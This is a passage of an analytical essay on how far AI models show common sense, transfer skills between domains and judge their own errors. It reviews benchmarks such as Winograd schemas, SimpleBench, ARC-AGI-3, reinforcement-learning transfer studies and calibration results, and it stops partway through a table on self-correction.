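The planning problems that models now solve come with complete written rules, but everyday situations don't. People handle them using facts that writers leave out because their readers already know them. In 2022 LeCun gave the example that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this, and that a model trained on text would never learn it however powerful it became. Within a year GPT-4 could predict that the object would move, so text apparently contains more of this knowledge than he thought, at least indirectly.

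Unwritten knowledge is also hard to test. Researchers have to write it down to ask about it, and the questions can then end up in a model's training data, which makes the results unreliable. They also have to word the questions without giving away the answers, which has proved harder than it sounds.

### Winograd schemas

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the history of the best-known attempt to test AI systems for common sense, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. The most famous begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but if the last word is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar and the order of the nouns are the same in both versions, so to choose correctly,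 a reader needs to know that one thing fails to fit inside another when the first is too big or the second is too small.

The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chose the last noun would answer "the suitcase" for both versions and be right about only one, so over many pairs it would score about 50%, the same as guessing. People score about 95%. Schema writers also have to avoid words that naturally go together. They can't use a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same text. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, completed about three an hour, and the standard collection never reached 300.

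For several years the Winograd Schema Challenge looked very hard. At its only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 related pronoun problems. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on 273 of the original sentences. That November, "WinoGrande", a paper introducing a much larger collection written by crowd workers, reported a score of 90.1% on the same 273 sentences. Models later came close to human performance on all the main collections.

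Davis and Leora Morgenstern had helped develop the challenge, but they and their co-authors, including Marcus, did not conclude that machines now had common sense. Some schemas had been easier than intended. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs far more often than trees, so a program could guess the answer from word associations alone. Other researchers found this kind of flaw in 37 of the 273 sentences. WinoGrande's problems often broke Levesque's rules too. When another team corrected for lax scoring, leftover clues and leaks from training data, the models' scores fell significantly. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation.

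Criticism of the test predates machines' success on it, though the designers may seem to have changed the standard afterwards. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The test's flaws are real, and other tests have similar ones. In HellaSwag, a model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work by Chizhov and colleagues, who found that models often picked the same answer when the researchers replaced the passage with irrelevant text. The old scores therefore can't establish that today's much stronger models have common sense, but these flaws don't show that the models lack it either.

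### Trick questions about everyday situations

SimpleBench is a newer test designed to mislead the model. Its 213 multiple-choice questions cover space, time, social situations and deceptive wording. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each question has six options, and every model answers it five times after being told to choose the most realistic answer. In 2024 SimpleBench described its questions as fully private, to prevent contamination.

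Scores on SimpleBench have risen quickly. On the November 2025 leaderboard, SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* listed GPT-4o at 17.8% (barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing), o1-preview at 41.7% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. In June 2026 the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko reported 81.9% for Claude Fable 5, and SimpleBench's own page gives the same score. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a browser company, lists scores from 8 September of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but Tabbit warns that it could not recheck them.

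The human score of 83.7% comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, that average is uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction, even before allowing for differences between the nine. The best models therefore do about as well as this small group, and it is too early to say that they do better. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, so progress hasn't been entirely smooth.

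Models did worse on a different set of trick questions. *BrainBench* (March 2026) tested eight leading models on 100 brainteasers that it describes as trivially easy for people. The best model scored 80.3%, and the models averaged only 40% in the hardest of the 20 categories. *BrainBench* attributes the errors to shortcuts that usually work, rather than to missing knowledge. Each category has only about five questions, so one or two awkward ones could account for a low category score.

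### Social understanding and physical intuition

Questions about other people's beliefs are especially vulnerable to memorization, because psychologists have used the same few stories for decades. In a typical one, Maya puts her keys in a drawer and goes outside, and her brother moves them to a coat pocket. The examiner asks where Maya will look first. A model that answers "the drawer" may be keeping track of what Maya believes, or it may be repeating the answer to a story it has seen many times. If the examiner adds that Maya watched her brother through the window, the correct answer becomes the coat pocket, and a model that relies on the familiar story will get it wrong.

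Altered stories like this are better evidence about common sense than a high score on a large published collection such as Social IQa, which has 38,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday social scenes. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists leaked data and inconsistent human baselines among the common problems with reasoning tests. SimpleBench includes social questions, but its headline score combines them with its other questions.

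An examiner can test physical intuition in a similar way with two video clips that are identical until the last second. In both, a ball rolls behind a screen. In the first clip it comes out the other side, and in the second the screen lifts to show that the ball has vanished. A system with ordinary expectations about objects should rate the second clip as less plausible, and neither clip has a caption or familiar phrase that could give away the answer.

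Physical AI Bench is broader, with questions about physical scenes in areas such as robotics and driving. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported in June that the best of 25 models, Cosmos-Reason2-32B, scored 70.8% on the benchmark's understanding questions. The entry gives no human score, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from weak intuition and how much from difficult or ambiguous questions.

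### Lapses or no consistent picture

People who expect rapid progress can treat the remaining errors as lapses, like a tired person putting the milk in the cupboard. On this reading, a model usually understands the situation, and lapses become rarer as models grow and train for longer. The alternative, which fits LeCun's view that language models lack a world model, is that the system never forms a consistent picture of the situation. It has learned a great many patterns, and it fails when the usual pattern leads to the wrong answer. The two readings predict different errors:

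| What the examiner does | If errors are lapses | If there is no consistent picture |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the same question again | The model usually gets it right | The model often repeats the error |
| Changes an irrelevant detail | Accuracy stays about the same | Some right answers become wrong |
| Asks related questions | The answers fit together | The answers contradict each other |
| Tests a better model on new kinds of question | Errors become rarer | Errors remain common |

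Given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," a model may correctly identify "it" as the trophy. If the model then recommends trying a smaller suitcase, it got the pronoun right without understanding what fitting means.

In February 2026, the AI company Opper tested the common sense of 53 models by asking whether someone who wanted to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Cnews.cz's *Mám jet do myčky autem, nebo jít pěšky?* reports that 42 of them recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, and 33 were never right.

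Rare lapses do not explain the results of those 33 models, because even a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly would miss ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. The models' explanations also suggest that they used a shortcut. According to Mynavi News' *50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか* (2026), models typically said that 50 metres was a short distance, or that walking was better for health and the environment. Perplexity's Sonar models recommended driving, but partly because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them uses energy.

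Wrong answers to the car wash question are weaker evidence that models lack common sense than they seem. Only 71.5% of 10,000 people who answered the same question chose to drive, and few would conclude that the rest don't know what a car wash is for. The test also lacks the second question of a Winograd schema, in which a small change reverses the correct answer. If the person only wanted to buy a sponge at the car wash, walking would be sensible, and a model that simply favoured driving would fail. Without that version, it is hard to tell whether Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model that was right all ten times, understood the question or just favoured driving. GPT-5 made mistakes, but reports of its score conflict, with Cnews.cz giving seven out of ten and Mynavi News 30%. The question has now appeared in news stories in several languages, so newer models may have seen it in training,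 and a correct answer from one would tell us very little.

### A test of consistency

The most useful recent evidence is Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, which tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some in words and some with images. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

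The five best models answered 96–98% of individual questions correctly. But their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across a family of questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

Suppose a model gets 97% of questions right. If its errors fall at random, it will get all four questions right in about 89% of families, since 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89. If its errors are all concentrated in a few families, it will get all four right in 97% of them. The actual drop is much closer to what random errors would produce. The best models also got at least one answer right in every family, so they don't seem to be missing whole skills, such as counting.

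That gives some support to the lapse reading, but we would also expect scattered errors from a model that is very sensitive to wording. It might answer three versions correctly and fail the fourth every time because of one misleading phrase. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know whether the model fails the same version repeatedly.

The comparison between models more clearly supports the view that the errors are lapses. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, even the weakest got at least one answer right in nearly every family of questions, but the share of families in which a model was consistently right ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Better models were more consistent on questions that were probably new to them, although companies may have trained them on similar ones.

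Many of the errors may have little to do with common sense. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts the steaming mugs may still correctly infer from the steam that the coffee is hot.

### Robots and models trained on video

A robot can't rely on familiar phrases, because it has to act on its expectations. If it misjudges how a stack of plates will behave, the plates fall. Business Data Solutions' *AI Benchmarks*, a second-hand summary, reports that robots had a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated handling tasks, but only 12% on household tasks in the real world. Because the tasks differ, the gap doesn't measure the effect of moving from simulation to the real world. The low household figure is consistent with LeCun's criticism of today's robots.

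A robot can drop a plate because its grip is weak or its camera is poor, even if the model controlling it can predict that a dropped plate will break. Researchers can look for the cause of a failure by having the model predict the result of each action before the robot moves. If it predicts that the plate will stay put and the plate falls, its representation of the situation was probably wrong. If it predicts the fall but the robot can't prevent it, the problem is more likely to be control.

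World models trained on video are designed to make such predictions, and LeCun expects them to handle unfamiliar situations better than language models do. A fair trial would use the same robot in homes that neither kind of model had seen. Each model would have the robot put away shopping that included unfamiliar objects, such as an oddly shaped jar or a bag with a hole in it. If the robot did far better with the video-trained model, that would support LeCun's diagnosis. If it did equally well with a language model also trained on images, it would be hard to maintain that such models can't form a usable picture of the physical world.

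### What would decide between the readings

Researchers could run a decisive test of common sense without a robot. They could write several hundred everyday situations after a model's training had ended, including some of a kind that earlier tests had not used. Each situation would come in several wordings with the same answer, plus a version in which one changed fact reversed the answer. They would also ask follow-up questions to check whether the model's answers were consistent, and a large group of people would answer all the same questions.

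The researchers would then ask the model each question many times and keep its most common answer, to remove random lapses. If a model is wrong 10% of the time at random, the majority of five answers will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the model's most common answers were as accurate and consistent as people's, and remained so across the rewordings and reversals, its remaining errors would be lapses. The sceptics would be right that it had no consistent picture if it either kept giving the same wrong answers to particular wordings or contradicted itself about the same situation far more often than people did, and if better models did no better on newly written situations.

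## Whether skill in one domain carries over to another

AI companies can train a model directly on any task that a computer can grade, including planning puzzles and everyday questions. But a lot of valuable work, such as choosing which research question to pursue, is hard to grade, so a model would have to improve at it partly by training on other tasks. Patel expects models to improve in this way. If Sutskever is right that models generalise much worse than people, these gains should be small or confined to closely related subjects. Gradualists would then have another reason to expect slow progress, because companies would have to build training tasks for one field after another.

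### Measuring transfer

Researchers can measure transfer by subtraction:

transfer from A to B = (score in B after training in A) − (score in B without that training)

Suppose a model scores 50% on legal problems and 60% on translation. A company trains a copy of it further on mathematics alone, and the copy scores 56% on the legal problems and 51% on translation. Transfer from mathematics was therefore +6 points for law and −9 points for translation. Negative transfer like this can happen because all of a model's skills depend on the same weights, so a change that helps one skill may damage another.

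Suppose another company trains a model on all three subjects, and it scores 75% in each. Nobody can tell from those scores whether any subject helped another. A copy trained without mathematics might also score 75% in law, which would mean that mathematics hadn't helped, or only 60%, which would mean that it had added 15 points. The company would have to pay for a second training run to find out, so most of the controlled evidence comes from smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

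### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 public reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics had not carried the gain over to other fields. Whether the gain carried over seemed to depend more on how a model was trained than on its size or design. To test this, they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and getting a reward if the final answer was right.

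| Test (scores in %) | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning questions (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies got much better at mathematics, but the one trained by imitation lost 8 points in coding and 27 in following instructions. The one trained by reinforcement learning improved on all 12 scores the researchers measured. Their explanation is that imitation pulls a model towards another model's way of writing, while reinforcement learning mostly strengthens things the model already writes. Reinforcement learning most changed the model's use of logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed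 its use of many words unrelated to the problem.

The gain in planning is suspiciously large, since training on mathematics can hardly have taught both copies that much about planning. A model that has only been pretrained often rambles or gives its answer in the wrong format, and almost any further training may fix that. The planning test accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics. Scores on the other three rose by 9.5 points on average, still a substantial gain from training on a different subject.

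### Which domains benefit

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guru, a collection of problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and reading tables. The researchers trained separate copies of a model on 3,000 problems from each domain and tested every copy on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the model was trained on a different domain. Scores in the other three domains improved much less unless the model was trained on them directly.

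The researchers suggest that pretraining text contains much mathematics, code and science, so the model already has skills in these subjects that further training can bring out. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment that controlled the pretraining data as well as the later training. Reasoning carried over to a new kind of setting only if the pretraining data included at least a little of that setting.

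Difficulty also mattered. In the Guru experiments, training in other domains helped with easy programming tasks, but it helped much less with competition mathematics and barely at all with the hardest tasks. Training on harder problems could even hurt performance in other domains. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on ordinary mathematics problems and another on mostly hard ones. The second did 6 points better on a school mathematics competition but 9 points worse on simple programming.

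A comparison of two finished models shows how narrow a gain can be. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a 32-billion-weight model that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics. It scored 47.5% on problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, while the Guru model of the same size scored 34.9%. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the Guru model scored 45.2% and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5%. The test gives partial credit, so a score this low may mean that Open-Reasoner-Zero also failed to put its answers in the expected form.

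Both of these studies used Qwen models, which makes the positive results harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random, so they can't have learned the improvement from the rewards. Other model families responded much less. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives a similar reason for caution. Its small models, trained on ordinary chat requests with a second model scoring their answers, improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as if they had trained on mathematics.

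In the other direction, training with an automatic checker brought only limited gains on open-ended requests, whatever the model practised on. Larger gains required a scoring model, and they grew as the practice requests became more open-ended. This is the controlled result most relevant to Patel's forecast, because it tests whether skill carries over from tasks a computer can check to tasks it can't. However, the models had at most 8 billion weights, and other AI models judged the open-ended answers.

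Some evidence suggests that larger models transfer more. In tests described in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), researchers put worked examples from one domain in the prompt and asked a question from another. The examples often made models with 3 to 7 billion weights perform worse, while models with 12 to 32 billion usually did better with more examples. This isn't transfer in the strict sense, since the weights never changed, but it suggests that results from small models may understate what large ones can do. Researchers have also lacked a good way to predict which domains a given kind of training will help or harm. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) presents a method that identifies the features inside a model that the training is likely to change and checks which domains those features are linked to.

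### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning only brings out skills that pretraining supplied, it may never take a model far beyond what people have already written down. To investigate this, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

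1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem only 2% of the time therefore has a 99.4% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

Pass@k can fall while accuracy on a single attempt rises. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. Afterward, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. Its average single-attempt accuracy has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the easier one.

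Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the untrained ones solved more when given tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, an untrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't explain the result. A program can't easily pass a full set of tests by chance, and the researchers also read the reasoning behind rare successes in mathematics. For 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the untrained model solved, it had produced at least one sound solution.

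Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, but often made them lose some of the rarer ones. Training models to imitate a stronger one instead increased the number of problems they solved, however many attempts they were given. Yue and colleagues said that longer training, better exploration or practice in interactive settings might change the result. This pattern still appeared in November 2026, when *What Broke & Why* reported that training had raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on one attempt by 2.1 points while its score over 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

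One reply is that the result depends on the task and the size of the model. On the AIME problems, Cheng and colleagues' smaller Guru model fell behind its untrained version at 64 attempts, but their larger one stayed ahead throughout. On zebra puzzles, which are probably rare in pretraining text, both sizes solved problems that the untrained models could not. Pass@k also changed with how randomly the model chose its words, so the researchers advise against treating it as a strict limit on what a model can solve.

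The total number of problems a model solves can also fall even as it starts solving new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes an experiment on problems that an untrained model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, while other problems that the model used to solve dropped out. Some of the apparent gains could come from simply trying again, since a model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts more than a quarter of the time. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all of eight attempts, and it then solved more of the difficult test problems within 256 attempts than the untrained model did.

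A model can gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at steps it already knows. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will solve the whole problem in about 0.6% of attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in roughly this way, by making simple steps reliable enough to combine.

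Several experiments show models combining steps in ways they had not practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on single problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to use arrangements of operations they had never practised, though some arrangements remained difficult.

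However, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained separately on greatest common divisors and on the roots of polynomials did no better on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a kind of solution the models had never practised. The evidence fits a middle position, that reinforcement learning can combine familiar skills in new ways but rarely produces a new skill.

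That limit may matter less to the forecasts than it seems. An ability that appears once in a million attempts is of little use until training makes it reliable, and many discoveries combine known ideas. OpenAI's models solved open mathematical problems, so even if reinforcement learning can only combine what a model already knows, that was enough for some original research. The limit would matter more if AI research needed an idea that couldn't come from combining existing ones, as Sutskever suspects it does.

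### ARC-AGI and unfamiliar games

Controlled experiments use small models, so the best available evidence about the largest ones comes from tests of unfamiliar tasks, especially Chollet's ARC-AGI. Its first two versions consist of the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier, with harder puzzles in the second. Models have now almost mastered both. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

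ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games that have no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and then win. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, but The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

Scores were low partly because the scoring squares a model's efficiency relative to a person's. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The person was the second-best of ten first-time players. A low score could therefore mean that a model had solved a game inefficiently, though most models at the time failed outright.

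Scores then rose very quickly. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives the figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Model | Standard harness | Company's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The main difference between the columns is memory. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. Before Astra's release, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. The company ran the model with two of its ordinary settings turned on, one that preserves its reasoning between moves and one that summarises older material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats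 Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the result as 38.3%. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may cover different sets of games.

Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that are open to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark. An earlier experiment shows why, since the skill was in the harness and didn't transfer to an unfamiliar game. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness designed by hand for one of the games, but 0% with the same harness in the unfamiliar game.

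ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% under the same conditions as its competitors, where it had to decide for itself what to remember. It scored 99.9% with the memory system that OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to how customers would use it. With that system, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting turned off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two conditions. Under the same conditions, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in one generation.

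Using OpenAI's memory system, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. The typical person here is the median player who finished the level, an easier standard than the second-best of ten. In a statement that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the result "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize calls it meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

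The games in the official test are not public, so Astra can't have memorized them, but it could have practised on many similar games. The Decoder raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra came later still, so the same doubt applies to it. If it practised on such games, its score shows transfer from one game to another, and games are much more like each other than like office work.

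### Scores that rise together and uneven results at work

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is why Epoch AI can usefully combine many tests into one index. This pattern is some evidence that training improves a general ability. But scores could also rise together because each new generation of models usually gets more computing power, more data and more practice tasks in every tested subject, even if learning one subject doesn't help with another.

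The two explanations lead to different predictions about work that nobody has turned into practice tasks. If a general ability is improving, models should get better at that work too, perhaps with a delay. If companies are training one subject at a time, their models' performance on it should lag behind. So far it does lag, as METR's staff found with the models' test designs and Patel found with video editing.

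Uneven results can also mislead, because a model that fails at a job may lack the right documents, tools or memory rather than the skill. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, Alberto wondered how a model that worked on research mathematics could fail at games that most people find fairly easy. Some of that contrast disappeared once OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning between moves. But the gap between checkable and uncheckable work also appears in the controlled experiments, where memory can't explain it, so transfer from one to the other is probably still weak.

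### How much data models and people need

Weak transfer would matter less if models could learn each new subject quickly. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million words in twenty years. By LeCun's estimate, a large model trains on at least 20 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, since the model's text covers far more subjects than any person learns, and the word count leaves out what people see and touch.

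Practice on a particular skill allows a cleaner comparison between models and people. In the Guru experiment on harder mathematics problems, training ran for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem. That is about 1.6 million attempts, or roughly 90 years of practice for a student making 50 attempts a day. After this training, the model solved 22% of the AIME problems. A keen student could probably do better after a few thousand practice problems. Larger models start with more knowledge and may need less practice, but companies rarely publish the figures that would show how much less.

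On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the typical person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure, but now says that leading models tend to play efficiently once they have worked out the rules. Action counts leave out the reasoning between moves and everything the player learned beforehand, which for people includes years of experience. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models always need far more trial and error than people do.

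These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of learning. In a single session, a model can now work out a small, closed system with very little experience. It doesn't keep that knowledge in its weights, and adding a lasting skill to them still takes an enormous amount of practice.

### An experiment that could decide the question

Researchers could test transfer properly by making three copies of one large model straight after pretraining. The first would get reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone. The second would get the same amount of training on easy questions, so that it learned little beyond following instructions and formatting its answers. The third would train directly on the target domains, to show how much improvement was possible.

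The targets would include a closely related subject such as physics, a puzzle with rules invented after pretraining, and work that no computer can grade, such as choosing which of ten proposed experiments to fund or editing an article for a particular audience. Experts would score this last kind of work without knowing which copy had produced it. If the copy with neither kind of training scored 40% on a target, the copy trained on mathematics and code 55%, and the copy trained directly on the target 70%, then training on mathematics and code would have provided half the gain of direct training.

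The researchers would repeat the experiment with several model sizes and more than one model family. They would also give each copy thousands of attempts at the checkable problems, to see whether training had made new solutions possible, and count how many examples each copy then needed to learn the target domain. If training on mathematics and code produced a large share of the possible gain on the invented puzzle and the ungraded work, and that share grew with model size, Patel would have good reason to expect narrow progress to become general. If the gains extended to physics but no further at every model size, companies would have to train their models on each field separately, and the sceptics would be right that these methods don't produce general transfer.

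## Whether AI systems can recognise and correct their own errors

A model that applies its skills in an unfamiliar field will also make mistakes there, often with nobody to point them out. The fast view depends on models catching most of these mistakes, because an automated researcher would work for weeks with little supervision. Three abilities would help: knowing how likely an answer is to be right, finding and repairing an error, and reporting an internal state. These abilities don't always go together. For example, a student can know that she gets a third of her long divisions wrong without being able to find the mistake in any of them.

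### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Suppose three models answer the same 20 questions and each gets 14 right:

| Stated confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | +20 points | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on ten questions (nine right), 50% on the other ten (five right) | 0 | 0.17 |

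The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the stated probability, and *yᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model with 70% confidence in every answer is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The model in the last row is more useful because five of its six errors are among its lower-confidence answers.

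On short questions, the best models can judge whether their answers are right about as well as a person can. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored the confidence they stated in their answers, with lower scores being better. Some questions required long calculations, and others asked for details that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a single volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% confidence every time.

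Good calibration, where a model's confidence matches its accuracy, does not reliably carry over from one task to another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on answering questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident but right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, except for mild overconfidence when the evidence was buried. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found a different pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, while Fable 5 was about 6 points underconfident.

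GPT-5.6 Sol was far more overconfident about research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's estimates of its chances averaged 61.7%, which implies settling about 54 of them, but it settled nine (10.3%).

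The gap may partly reflect how the model chose the problems. Anyone who picks the tasks that look easiest will also pick many whose difficulty they have underestimated, so the model might have been less overconfident about problems someone else had chosen. Its forecasts were still somewhat informative, since a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, but only 5 of the other 70. The strength of this ranking is uncertain because the model solved only nine problems, some of them with the same argument.

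*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to estimate, before starting work, whether they can solve a question and, after finishing, whether their particular answer is right. These are different judgements, and a research agent would need the first to choose projects and the second to decide when a result is ready to use.

Training can improve calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors, and afterwards most of the model's remaining errors came with low confidence. They think the pretrained model already contained the information and training helped the model state it. But this training needs answers that someone can mark, so it is unclear how far the improvement would extend to research questions with no known answers.

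### Self-correction from 2023 to 2024

In 2023, two methods seemed to show that models could improve their own work without any change to their weights. In one, *Reflexion*, an agent attempts a task, gets a signal from its environment (such as a failed test), writes a summary of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. *Reflexion* reported gains of 22 percentage points on AlfWorld (simulated household tasks), 20% on HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and up to 11% on programming problems.

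*Self-Refine* (2023) had a single model write a draft, criticise it and revise it without external feedback, repeating the cycle until it met a stopping condition. On a task that required working a list of concepts into a text, the model's score rose from 44% to 67%.

In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that many reported gains from self-correction depended on how researchers had set up the test. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer questions, review their answers and answer again. In one version, the researchers checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the review once the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

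| Model and questions (accuracy in %) | First answer | Review stops once the answer is right | Two reviews with no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
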